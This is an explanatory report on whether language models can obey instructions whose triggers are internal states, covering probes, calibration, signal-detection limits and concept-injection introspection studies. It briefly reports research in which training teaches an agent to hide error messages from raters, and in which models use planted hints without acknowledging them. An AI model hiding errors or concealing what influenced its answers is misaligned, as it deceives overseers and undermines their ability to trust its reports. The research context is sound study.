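# Instructions conditioned on internal states a model cannot perceive

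## What is an instruction with a hidden trigger?

Large language models are programs that learn from very large amounts of text and write text in reply to requests. Companies and users steer them mostly by writing instructions in ordinary language. Many instructions apply only under some condition, and sometimes that condition is a fact about the model itself that does not appear in the text it is given. Examples include "do not repeat your training data", "flag any answer you are unsure of" and "ignore what you learned from source X", where X might be a discredited encyclopedia.

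Each of these instructions has a *trigger*, the condition for acting, and an *action*, what to do when that condition holds. The table compares them with a more ordinary instruction.

| Instruction | Trigger | Action | Where the evidence for the trigger lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer in French if the user writes French | The user's message is in French | Reply in French | In the message |
| Do not repeat your training data | The coming sentence was in the training data | Write something else | In the training data, which the model no longer has |
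| Flag when unsure | The model is unsure of its answer | Add a warning | Inside the model, while it computes |
| Ignore what you learned from source X | A belief came from X | Answer without it | In the training history, and in what shapes the answer |

Someone who knew nothing about the model could read a stack of conversations and mark every message to which the French rule applies. Nobody could do that for the other three, because their triggers are hidden, meaning that the text in front of the model does not determine whether they hold.

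Companies write such instructions for their own products. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (2026) tells the model to say so when it is "not certain something it recalls is true and on-point", and the 9 November version of its *Claude Opus 5 System Prompt* (2026) has the same wording. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 3 System Prompt* (2026) contains a stranger instruction, already present in July 2024. If an answer contains precise information of a kind "unlikely to be found more than once or twice on the internet", the model must add a reminder that it may hallucinate, that is, present false information as fact. OpenAI (2025), the developer of ChatGPT, lists expressing uncertainty as one way its models can reduce the impact of their errors.

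Some real instructions have triggers that are only sometimes hidden. The Fable 5.1 prompt also forbids the model to reproduce passages from books. The trigger is in the request when a user asks for the first page of a named novel, but not when the model starts reproducing a published passage while writing something else.

### What a model has to work with

*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) defines a present-day model as its trained parameters together with the architecture that uses them. Most of the parameters are *weights*, numbers set during training that determine the strength of the connections in the network. In *pre-training*, the first and most expensive stage, a language model is trained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous body of text, and each text shifts the weights slightly. Later stages, which the *International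 AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) groups as *post-training*, refine the model's behaviour. One of them is *instruction tuning*, in which developers train the model on examples of instructions paired with suitable replies.

The *prompt* is the input that the finished model processes. A *system prompt* is a standing text that the company running the service puts at the start of a conversation. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company uses its own to supply up-to-date information and encourage certain behaviours. While the model processes a prompt, each layer of the network produces intermediate numbers called *activations*. They depend on the weights and the prompt, and they change with every new piece of text. If a model has passing states such as uncertainty, they exist in its activations.

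An instruction in a prompt changes a model's activations but not its weights, and it doesn't give the model a copy of the training data. A model told not to repeat its training data has weights produced by that data, but it has no list of the texts to check a sentence against.

Researchers can examine a model's activations even when its answers reveal nothing. They usually do this with a *probe*, a small classifier. They record activations over many cases, label each case (right answer or wrong answer, for instance), train the classifier on some of them and test whether it predicts the labels of the rest. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace the method back to studies of whether a layer's activations contain information such as syntactic categories or sentence length. *What do your logits know?* (2026) cites later work in which probes recovered the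 correct answers to questions that the model had answered with a hallucination.

That result shows why we need two more terms. A *trace* is any difference in the model's internal activity between cases where the trigger holds and cases where it does not. A *readout* is the model's use of that trace in producing its output. A successful probe shows that a trace exists, but not whether there is a readout. As *What do your logits know?* stresses, probing measures whether information is available, not whether the model uses it. In the hallucination case, the model gave a wrong answer even though the right one was available internally.

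The strength of a trace is usually measured by *AUROC*. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) explains it for confidence scores as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 means the scores separate the two groups perfectly. The measure works for any two groups, including texts from inside and outside the training data.

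The last pair also calls for a distinction between membership and memorization. *Membership* means that a text was in the training data. *Memorization* means that the model can reproduce the text word for word, for which *Retracing the Past* (2025) requires a match of at least 50 consecutive tokens. Memorization implies membership, as *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) points out. Most training texts, however, never become reproducible in this way. Earlier work reviewed in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found that memorization increases with model size and with the number of times a text recurs in the data.

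Read literally, "Do not repeat your training data" bans any text that appeared in the training data. That would rule out much of ordinary English, since a phrase like "thank you for your patience" almost certainly appeared there thousands of times. People who write the instruction presumably want to stop the model from reproducing long memorized passages.

### Three kinds of hidden trigger

Hidden triggers differ in what they are about, and some give a model much better prospects of detection than others.

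Some triggers depend on the model's *training history*, such as whether a text was in the data, how often it appeared, who published it, or whether it predates a certain date. The Opus 3 rule about information found once or twice on the internet comes close to being a trigger of this kind. Training ended before the conversation began, and what remains is its effect on the weights, which need not preserve the source. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) argues that learning from text should preserve distributional patterns more consistently than "archival particulars", and that training provides no general link between what a model learned and where it came from. For example, a model may have learned the boiling point of ethanol from many pages and be unable to tell which. The argument describes a tendency, so it allows exceptions. A model may still recognize a source with a peculiar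 style or subject from the content alone.

Uncertainty, if a model has it, is present while the model produces the answer, so a trace of it is easier to expect. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) holds that the internal computation contains information that separates grounded answers from invented ones, but that the standard interface passes on only the final text. Unexpectedly, according to the same paper, a model often fabricates with low entropy, meaning that it puts most of its probability on a few possible next tokens, and shows higher entropy when it retrieves less common knowledge. Such a trace would be real, but it would not match what "unsure" means in English.

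Some hidden triggers depend on what caused the model's current answer. "Tell me if my opinion influenced you" and "disregard the hint in the question" are examples. The opinion and the hint are visible in the prompt, but the prompt doesn't show whether either changed the answer, because that depends on what the model would have written without it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers planted hints about the answer in the prompt. The models used the hints but acknowledged them in only a minority of their reasoning traces, the intermediate steps that some models write out before they answer. A researcher can run the question with and without the hint and compare the answers, but a model partway through an answer has only that one run.

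"Ignore what you learned from source X" involves two of these. It depends on training history (whether X taught the model a belief) and on causes (whether that belief is shaping this particular answer).

### Calibration and discrimination

A model's confidence can be accurate in two ways, and the instruction "flag when unsure" depends on only one of them. *Calibration* is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right. *Discrimination* is how much higher confidence is on right answers than on wrong ones.

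Take a model that answers 100 questions, gets 60 right and states "60%" every time. It is perfectly calibrated. The usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − mean confidence in bin|

All 100 answers fall in one bin with accuracy 0.60 and confidence 0.60, so the calibration error is zero. If the instruction is to flag every answer below 70% confidence, the model flags all 100, including the 60 right ones. If the threshold is 50%, it flags none. No threshold separates the right answers from the wrong ones, because they all have the same confidence. AUROC counts each tie between a right and a wrong answer as half, so it is 0.5.

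A second model also gets 60 right but is badly overconfident. It states 95% confidence on 60 answers, of which 50 are right, and 85% on the other 40, of which 10 are right. Its calibration error is 0.6 × 0.12 + 0.4 × 0.60, or about 0.31, which is very high. Its AUROC is 0.79. If it is told to flag every answer below 90%, it flags 40 answers, 30 of them wrong, and so catches three quarters of its errors. This makes it much better than the first model for flagging. Its stated confidence is also easy to correct from outside. Replacing 95% with 83% and 85% with 25% removes the calibration error without changing the AUROC.

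The same separation appears in experiments. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports calibration errors of 0.16 to 0.27 for the stated confidence of four models. Relabelling the confidence levels outside the model cut these errors to between 0.005 and 0.032. Such relabelling could not change the AUROC of 0.53 to 0.60, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Another confidence measure in the same study had an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.75, so the stated confidence left out available information.

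Low calibration error can hide such a difference. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026), three confidence signals all had calibration errors of around 0.04, but the one based on the model's behaviour had more than double the resolution of stated confidence. Resolution is the extent to which accuracy differs between confidence levels. The comparison is a little rough because the pooled figures cover different sets of questions for each signal.

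Training can also change one quantity without the other. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen3-8B with a reward for calibrated confidence. Its calibration error fell, but its AUROC did not rise. The model had shifted among a few confidence values it used often until its average confidence matched its accuracy. A developer who looked only at calibration would have thought the model was getting better at "flag when unsure", even though its flags would have been no better.

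### Four requirements for obedience

A model can obey an instruction with a hidden trigger only if four conditions hold. A trace of the trigger must exist, the model must be able to read that trace, the words of the instruction must connect to what the model reads, and the model must be able to change the behaviour on demand. This list is the report's own way of organising the topic, not an established theory.

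The trace comes first because everything else depends on it, and a weak trace limits how well even an otherwise perfect model could obey. The activations differ whether the AUROC is 0.55 or 0.95, but only an AUROC of 0.95 would support a reliable flag.

Readout can fail even where the trace is strong. People have the same problem. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) gives the example of someone who hears "hello" and knows which word it was, but has no access to how the brain told it apart from "yellow". The paper finds that models can sometimes monitor and report their intermediate computations, though not consistently across tasks. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) inserted the internal pattern for a known concept into a model's activations and measured how this affected the model's reports about its own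 state. In some scenarios, the model detected the insertion and named the concept correctly. Readout is therefore possible for some states, but whether it works for a given trigger has to be tested.

The connection to the instruction's words is easier to overlook. Suppose a model flags every question about medieval bishops because it usually answers them badly. Its flags will often be right, but they depend on the topic, so the model will wrongly flag a question about a bishop it knows well. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) call this *causal bypass*, meaning that a self-report relies on signals correlated with its subject but causally unrelated to it. They found that straightforward training on examples of self-reports produces this. The natural test is to change the internal state, keep the visible text the same,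 and see whether the report changes. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) adopts this test from Lindsey under the name of grounding.

Control over the behaviour depends more on the action than on the trigger, and some actions are much harder than others. Adding a warning takes only a few extra words. Ignoring source X is much harder, because even a model that could identify every belief it got from X would have to produce the answer it would have given had it never seen X, and no prompt can alter the weights that carry X's influence.

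Models can also fail to follow instructions whose triggers are visible. *ComplexIF* (2026) tests how well models satisfy explicit constraints spread over several turns of a conversation. It remains "far from solved" by the 14 models evaluated, even though it includes only tasks on which a strong model had met every constraint. So a model's failure to follow an instruction doesn't prove that the trigger is hidden. To check, a researcher can keep the action and replace the trigger with a visible one, for example by asking for a warning on every question about medieval bishops. If the model then gives the warnings reliably, the difficulty with "flag when unsure" lies in the trigger.

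## Why does a clear instruction fail when its trigger is hidden?

A model can follow a conditional instruction such as a company's rule to flag any order whose total exceeds a limit and approve the rest. According to *Test, then Route* (2026), a model carries out a rule of this form in two steps, first testing the condition against the input and then routing to one of the two actions. In one experiment, a model followed its rule with 96% accuracy. When the researchers replaced its layer 20 activity with activity from a run that had the opposite outcome, the answer flipped in 99% of cases.

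When the trigger is hidden, the model can still carry out the instructed action, such as adding a warning or rephrasing a sentence, but it has trouble telling when to do so. It can only rely on a signal that differs between cases where the trigger holds and cases where it doesn't, and the size of that difference sets an exact limit on how reliably it can follow the instruction.

### The limit

Suppose that a model's decision to act depends on a signal S. This can be anything available to the model, from a word in the prompt to its entire pattern of activations. Let P₁(s) be the probability that the signal has the value s when the trigger holds, P₀(s) the same probability when it does not, and a(s) the probability that the model acts on seeing s. The model then acts at these two rates:

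H = Σ a(s) × P₁(s) when the trigger holds (the hit rate)

F = Σ a(s) × P₀(s) when it does not (the false-alarm rate)

Perfect obedience means H = 1 and F = 0. The *total variation distance* between P₁ and P₀ is the sum of P₁(s) − P₀(s) over all the values of s where P₁(s) is larger. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. H − F cannot exceed it:

H − F = Σ a(s) × [P₁(s) − P₀(s)]

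≤ Σ [P₁(s) − P₀(s)], summed only where P₁(s) > P₀(s)

The second line follows because a(s) lies between 0 and 1 and dropping negative terms can only raise a sum. For example, if a signal is high for 70% of copied sentences and 40% of original ones, the distance is 0.30. A model reaches that limit by acting exactly when the signal is high.

The proof assumes only that the trigger affects the action through S. The limit describes the trace if S is all of the model's activity, but if S is only the part that influences the output, the limit describes the readout and can be much lower. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) reports a gap between the two in GPT-OSS-20B, on problems with an unstated constraint. A probe at layer 20 detected the constraint with 88% accuracy, but transplanting the constraint information into a failing run barely changed the answer.

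Rewording the instruction does not directly help, because the same words are in the prompt whether or not the trigger holds. A prompt can change what information the model has about the trigger, for instance by making it write out its reasoning first, but that information is also limited.

We need to assume a shape for the two distributions to turn an AUROC into a limit on H − F. The usual choice is two normal curves with equal variance. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) use this assumption in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* to study when language models act. They call the distance between the curves, in units of their standard deviation, the *sensitivity* d′. AUROC is then Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. H − F is largest when the model acts above the midpoint between the curves, where it equals 2Φ(d′/2) − 1.

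| AUROC | d′ | Acts when trigger holds | Acts when it does not | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.36 | 57.1% | 42.9% | 14 points |
| 0.83 | 1.35 | 75.0% | 25.0% | 50 points |
| 0.94 | 2.20 | 86.4% | 13.6% | 73 points |

In the four-model experiment described earlier, the best AUROC that stated confidence achieved was 0.60. A model with only that signal, used as well as possible, would flag 57% of its wrong answers and 43% of its right ones, a difference of 14 points. That difference varies with the shape of the ROC curve, but as long as a higher signal always makes the trigger more likely, the maximum difference at this AUROC is between 11 and 20 points.

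### Rare triggers

The limit applies to the model's detection and false-alarm rates, but a user sees only its flags. Suppose, in a made-up example, that a model copies 20 of every 1,000 sentences it writes from its training data. If it catches 60% of the copied sentences and wrongly flags 10% of the original ones, it flags 12 copied sentences and 98 original ones. Only 12 of its 110 flags, or 11%, are correct.

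This signal is decent, corresponding to an AUROC of about 0.86 in the normal model. For half of the flags to be right at the same hit rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 1.2%, which requires an AUROC of about 0.96. If a missed copy and a false alarm count equally, the model makes 106 errors by flagging and 20 by never flagging.

### What a model can do instead

That comparison suggests what a model with a weak signal will tend to do if training pushes it towards fewer costly errors. It should act on a signal value s only if

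P₁(s) ÷ P₀(s) > (share of cases without the trigger × cost of a false alarm) ÷ (share with the trigger × cost of a miss)

With 20 copied sentences in 1,000, and misses and false alarms counted as equally bad, the threshold on the right-hand side is 49. A signal with an AUROC of 0.60 practically never reaches that ratio, so the best policy is to *act never*. Even at 0.83, the best policy catches only about 1% of the copied sentences. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold drops to 0.49. The model with the weaker signal should then flag about 98% of copied sentences and 96% of original ones, which is almost the same as *act always*. In both cases, the relative weight of the two errors determines the best policy almost regardless of the signal.

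The remaining option is to *act on a visible stand-in*, a feature of the text that tends to accompany the trigger. Flagging every question about medieval bishops was an example. The same limit applies to a stand-in, but only for a particular mix of cases. If the mix changes, a stand-in that worked well can become useless or even misleading.

The prompt's own format may even supply a stand-in for the hidden trigger. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025), models answered logic problems with "True" or "False" and, in one condition, could also answer "Unknown". Offering "Unknown" lowered accuracy on answerable problems by 19.8 points. The models' written reasoning changed much less. A separate classifier failed to recover the right answer from it in 37.0% of cases, up from 34.4%. The extra option seems to have triggered many of the abstentions,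 but it did not necessarily suppress a right answer each time, since the reasoning behind them pointed to the wrong answer almost as often as to the right one.

Philosophers have asked whether people can always tell when a rule applies to them. Timothy Williamson argues in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000) that hardly any condition is always detectable by the person who is in it. In his example, a woman wakes up freezing, warms up very slowly and feels hot by noon, attending throughout to whether she feels cold. Suppose that whenever she feels cold, she knows it. She cannot notice a change over one millisecond, and knowledge requires that she could not easily have been wrong, so if she knows that she feels cold at one moment, she must still feel cold a millisecond later. Repeating this step implies that she feels cold at noon, which is false, so at some moment she must feel cold without being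 able to know it. Critics reject the millisecond step, which Srinivasan (2013) defends in *Are We Luminous?* with an empirical claim about the limited precision of human beliefs. In *Normativity without Cartesian Privilege*, Srinivasan (2015) applies the argument to rules of the form "do this if and only if C", where C is the rule's "triggering condition". She concludes that no rule can guide people in every case, and that a competent person who knows a rule can break it blamelessly. A rule can still be useful even if its trigger is wholly opaque. Srinivasan's example is a rule that lottery players should buy a Ferrari today if and only if their ticket will win tomorrow, which they can probably follow by never buying one. Williamson's argument establishes only that borderline failures exist, and how common they are in people or in models is an empirical question.

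### Average shift and selective obedience

An instruction with a hidden trigger can improve results without making the model any better at detecting the trigger. Suppose a model writes 1,000 sentences, 20 of them copied from its training data, and the instruction "do not repeat your training data" leads it to rephrase half of everything it writes. The number of copied sentences falls to 10, but the model also rewrites 490 sentences that were fine. A company that counted only the copies would conclude that the model obeys the instruction. The same question of interpretation arises for a prompt that lowered copying on average, discussed two sections below.

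An *average shift* moves H and F together, whereas *selective obedience* widens the gap between them. The raw gap can mislead, however, because it also changes when a model with a fixed signal merely moves its threshold. Signal detection theory therefore separates sensitivity from the *criterion* c, which measures reluctance to act. With z as the inverse of Φ:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

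An instruction that changes c without changing d′ makes the model more or less willing to act, but no better at choosing when to act. To distinguish a change in willingness from a change in accuracy, a researcher needs to measure how often the model acts when the trigger is present and when it is absent, both with and without the instruction.

On a test of when to call a software tool, Dong and colleagues found that gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had almost the same balanced accuracy (0.65 and 0.64), although gemma-2-9b rarely called the tool and Phi-3.5-mini called it on most examples. They also shifted the criterion of several models by adding a fixed direction to the activations. Training four models to imitate copies of themselves altered in this way made the shift permanent, with no significant change in sensitivity.

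Ordinary prompts often have the same effect. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 simple classification tasks and warned them in the prompt that one of the two answers carried a high risk. The models generally became more reluctant to give that answer. In every task, GPT-5's criterion was below −0.6 under one warning and above 0.6 under the opposite one. Sensitivity changed clearly in only 4 of 27 comparisons, three of them involving GPT-5.

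*Dr. No* (Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) tested LLaVA 1.6, an older open model that processes images, on multiple-choice questions about pictures, some of which had no answer. A prompt encouraging refusal raised correct refusals from 33.2% to 93.8%, but correct answers to the answerable questions fell from 37.5% to 6.1%. The trigger here is technically visible, since the picture and the question determine whether an answer exists, but the same limit applies to any signal the model detects poorly.

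Other prompts have been more selective. In the same study, Qwen3.5-2B raised its correct refusals on mathematics problems from 71.0% to 82.4% and lost only 3.8 points of accuracy on solvable ones. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test built around unanswerable questions, reports that a system prompt increased abstention without significantly lowering the share of abstentions that were justified. If the prompt had only made models abstain more readily, that share would normally have fallen, because they would have abstained on weaker evidence. The prompt was therefore probably somewhat selective, and here too the question itself can reveal the trigger. The mitigating prompts in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* did much worse. Averaged across models, they improved results by 0.01 to 0.04 where the unstated constraint applied and worsened them by 0.44 to 0.47 on the same scale where it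 did not.

### Why instruction tuning does not supply the missing link

Instruction tuning mostly lacks the information needed to teach models to connect "when unsure" or "your training data" with the right internal signal. A person who writes an example answer with a warning doesn't know what this particular model is unsure of, so the example teaches the model to add warnings to questions of that sort.

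Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give the kind of answers people prefer when they compare them, has the same gap. A rater who cannot search the training data gives the same reward to two sentences that look equally original, even if one of them is copied, so the model is rewarded for appearing to follow the instruction whether or not it does.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. In their model, raters see only part of what happened and form a belief about the rest. When the events fully determine what the raters see, training with unlimited comparisons produces the behaviour whose outcome looks best to them, even if another outcome is actually better. In their example, an agent installs software and can hide the error messages. If raters interpret a clean log optimistically, the agent learns to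 hide errors. Apparent and actual value would match if raters knew exactly how the agent behaves and reasoned perfectly, but Lang and colleagues consider this unrealistic.

The agent in the example has access to the error message, but a model may have no better access to a hidden trigger than the rater does. In that case, training can link the action only to visible features of the text. This argument is strongest when the trigger concerns the model's training history. It is weaker for uncertainty, because raters who check facts get some evidence of errors, which are related to uncertainty, though rewards for guessing create a separate problem there.

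Labels that match the trigger can improve sensitivity. Dong and colleagues trained four models on correct answers to their questions about when to use a tool, and accuracy on held-out questions rose by 17 to 24 points, but the gain did not reliably carry over to other tests. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) found a sharper failure of transfer when models judged whether a person or an AI had written German texts. Probes separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' answers did not, and post-training lowered the sensitivity of those answers by 0.34 on average. Adding 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to the training data improved the judgments on newspaper and textbook material. The same training made the models rank human and AI chat messages the wrong way round, because they had learned a stand-in for authorship that was valid for the labelled texts.

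Laubrock also reports a case where ordinary post-training helped. Several base models represented the truth of negated statements almost perfectly but did not use it in their answers, while their post-trained versions did. Raters can check whether a statement is true, which may explain the difference, though the study did not test this.

### Failures on visible triggers, and a control

Models also fail to follow visible instructions outside *ComplexIF*. In *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, Camassa and Shiller (2026) told 13 models to behave in a certain way throughout a conversation, for example by answering every question with "USA". They then inserted up to 50 earlier replies in which the model appeared to do something else, such as answering "EU". With fixed answers like these, average obedience ranged from 1% for Qwen3 235B to 99% for Llama 3.3 70B. Reasoning before the answer raised obedience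 from 17% to 64% for GPT-5.2 and from 2% to 68% for Hermes-4 70B, though Hermes sometimes reasoned its way to the correct behaviour and then followed the pattern anyway. The instructions applied to every question, so the models had no trigger to detect, but a competing pattern could still make them disobey.

Phrasing can also affect whether a model follows an instruction. In *Do LLMs “Know” Internally When They Follow Instructions?*, Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2025) gave four small models, now old, simple instructions such as avoiding certain keywords. Before a model began its reply, a probe could predict whether it would comply on a new task, with an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.88. On new types of instruction, the probe was close to chance. The direction it found was related more to the prompt's phrasing than to the task's difficulty. Phrasing or the surrounding conversation could equally explain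 why a model fails to flag uncertain answers.

A controlled experiment can separate these explanations. A researcher first asks a model each question many times and sorts the questions by whether its answers agree, a rough measure of uncertainty. The researcher then pairs each question that gets stable answers with an unstable one on the same topic and of similar length. Every question appears once with a star beside it and once without, so the star is unrelated to uncertainty. One group of prompts contains the instruction "add a warning if the question has a star", and another contains "add a warning if you are unsure". The prompts are otherwise identical, and each trigger holds in half of the cases. A third group, with neither instruction, shows how often the model adds warnings anyway.

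The design is based on work by Dong and colleagues, who paired each of two tools with each of two situations. A humidifier helps in a very dry room and harms in a dangerously wet one, while a dehumidifier does the reverse. A model that relies only on a bias toward humidifiers, or toward answering yes, cannot get all four questions right.

*The Model Says Walk* (2026) offers a precedent for the scoring. It tested models on 100 scenarios, each with one version where an unstated constraint applied and another where it did not. Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly in every version with the constraint, which alone would look like perfect obedience. But in 19 scenarios, its usual choice still followed the constraint after the researchers had removed it. Llama 4 Scout switched correctly in 41 scenarios, followed the constraint in both versions in 39 and ignored it in both in 19. In the remaining scenario,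 it followed the constraint only when it did not apply.

A model in the star experiment might warn on 95% of starred questions and 3% of unstarred ones, but on 45% of unstable questions and 40% of stable ones. Its difficulty would then lie with the hidden trigger. If it also ignored the stars, the researcher could conclude little about uncertainty. If it separated unstable from stable questions well, the researcher would still need the grounding test from the previous section to rule out a stand-in that the matching had missed.

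## How much can a model perceive of its own internal states?

Lindsey applies the grounding test, which changes a model's internal state but not the text, using *concept injection*. This method relies on *steering*, an established way to push a model towards a topic by adding a vector (here, a list with one number for each activation) to the model's activations while it runs.

### Concept injection

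Lindsey gave a model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and recorded its activations just before the reply. Subtracting the average recording for other words left a vector specific to bread. In a new conversation, Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its network, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. On injection trials, Lindsey added the vector to the activations at one layer, from just before the question until the end of the reply. Control trials used the same text without the vector.

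A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent, named the injected concept, and reported an injected thought before mentioning that concept. The order matters because a model that has already written "bread" for no reason could infer from its own text that something is wrong.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best strength and the best layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the network. Anthropic's released models never claimed to detect anything in 100 control trials, although the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3%.

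The model did not report most injections, even when they clearly affected its output. After an injection of "ocean", it once replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The injection influenced the model's wording but not its answer about whether it detected an injected thought. Stronger injections often made the model ramble about the concept or produce garbled text.

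An injection might also push a model towards answering yes to any question. Lindsey checked this by injecting the same vectors while asking unrelated questions whose normal answer is no, and found no increase in yes answers from Opus 4.1. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) ran a similar check on a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, at 40 combinations of layer and strength. Injections raised the model's preference for "Yes" as much on questions like "Can humans breathe underwater?" as on the question about injected thoughts, so its apparent detections were not evidence of introspection.

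The prompt's explanation of the set-up also mattered. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 replies under injection suggested it had noticed the concept.

In an experiment closer to ordinary use, Lindsey forced a model to answer with an out-of-place word such as "bread" and then asked whether it had meant to say it. Models usually answered that the word was an accident. When Lindsey injected the pattern for "bread" at positions before the forced answer, Opus 4.1 more often answered that the word was intentional, and sometimes made up a reason for it. Injecting the pattern after the answer had no such effect. The model apparently checked the word against its own earlier activity, although nobody had asked it to introspect.

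### How a model detects an injection

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines how Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, produces these reports. The researchers divided the activity of the network's layers into *features*, patterns that each respond to a particular kind of content. They found "gate" features that promote the answer "No" by default. An injected vector activates many earlier features, called "evidence carriers", which suppress the gates. When the researchers reset the gates to their normal values during an injection, the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying the gates' suppressed values into a run without an injection made the model report an injection up to 25.1% of the time.

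The reports thus depend on an internal process that responds to the change. But naming the injected concept relied on largely different mechanisms in later layers, so a model can detect the change without being able to identify the concept.

Post-training creates much of this ability. The base version of Gemma 3 27B, which has had only pre-training, claimed to detect a thought on about 40% of trials whether or not one had been injected. OLMo-3.1-32B, whose intermediate versions are public, began to tell the two cases apart after direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favour the better of two replies. It could not do so after the preceding stage, which trained it only on good examples. Models never encounter concept injection in training, as Lindsey notes, so preference training can improve a model's ability to report an internal state that no rater labelled. This is an exception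 to the previous section's argument that such training links actions only to visible features.

Macar and colleagues also suspected that models learn to deny having thoughts. When they removed the direction in Gemma's activations that produces refusals, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. The removal may mostly have lowered the model's threshold for reporting an injection, rather than made it more accurate. In the normal model from the previous section, the rates after the removal correspond to a d′ of about 1.8, or an AUROC of 0.90. With the same d′ and a stricter threshold, a model that detected 10.8% of injections would have a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, which is hard to distinguish from zero. The unmodified Gemma may therefore have had an equally good signal but rarely reported injections.

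### Smaller models and other internal changes

Results from smaller open models are much weaker. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered the internal computation of eight models with between 0.5 and 15 billion parameters and asked them whether anything had changed. Over 11,216 pairs of altered and unaltered runs, their reports had an AUROC of 0.5007, which is chance level. Probes on two of the models recognized altered runs with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy, so the alterations left a detectable trace in those models. Ferrara also trained a copy of one model for the task, and it made no errors on 200 test trials, which shows that the questions were answerable.

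One model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, gave the same yes-or-no answer on every scorable trial, but its stated confidence tended to be lower when Ferrara had altered its computation (AUROC 0.647). An instruction to act "if something has changed" would have failed with this model, while an instruction to act when its confidence fell below some level would have worked slightly better than chance.

*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) found a similar gap with an injected "pain" state. The state changed a model's behaviour, and researchers could decode it from the activations at the point where the answer forms. But the rate at which the model reported the state never exceeded the rate in matched controls, except in one case, by 2.2 percentage points.

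Small models did better when they had to say where a change had occurred. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* gave models a text with ten marked positions and either injected a concept at one of them or injected nothing. The models had to name the position or answer "none", which largely removes the bias towards "Yes". A random guess among the ten positions is right 10% of the time.

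| Model | Correct position after an injection | Correct "none" without an injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66% | 88% |

These are averages over six ways of labelling the positions, and accuracy varied widely between them. Llama correctly answered "none" on 97% of trials with letters in alphabetical order, but on only 13% with digits in random order. The researchers had also chosen the layer, the strength and the 300 concepts that worked best in earlier trials, whereas Ferrara did not select for detectable changes. The favourable figures show what these models can do under good conditions, while Ferrara's probably give a better idea of how well they would detect an arbitrary internal change.

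### Predicting labels from a model's own activations

Ji-An and colleagues (2025) devised a test that requires no injection. They chose a direction in a model's activations, such as the one that best separates descriptions of ethical violations from harmless ones. They measured how far the activations for each sentence pointed in that direction and used the result to give the sentence one of two labels. The model then saw example sentences with their labels and had to predict the label of a new sentence. Because the labels came from the model's own activations, Ji-An and colleagues took successful predictions as evidence that the model could monitor those activations.

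Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel object in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) that the model may just be classifying the sentences. If activation is high mostly for sentences that describe a wrong, a model can learn that pattern from the examples without monitoring its own activations. They tested this in two ways on Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B.

Shuffling the ethical labels before finding the direction meant that the direction no longer corresponded to any meaning in the sentences. It was still a definite direction in the activations, so a model that could monitor its activations might have tracked it. But accuracy fell close to what a model would get by always giving the more common label.

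For directions found without ethical labels, a classifier trained on the word vectors that enter the network's first layer did about as well as the model, and sometimes better. Results were similar in a related test of whether models can monitor which of two conflicting beliefs dominates, such as Paris or Rome as the capital of France. Gemma 3 27B predicted one set of labels from this test with 48% accuracy, while a classifier that saw only the vectors for the subject and the false answer ("France" and "Rome") reached 57%.

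The shuffled control undermines the evidence from label prediction that models can perceive their internal states, but it doesn't prove that they can't. The network may not normally use a direction fitted to random labels, so a model could have access to its uncertainty and still fail to report where its activations fall along that direction.

### Changed activations or a changed prompt

Singh and colleagues raise a different objection to concept injection, namely that a model may detect that something is odd without detecting that the oddity is in its activations. They added a "gaslight" condition, in which nothing was injected but the prompt pushed a concept with sentences such as "You are obsessed with apples".

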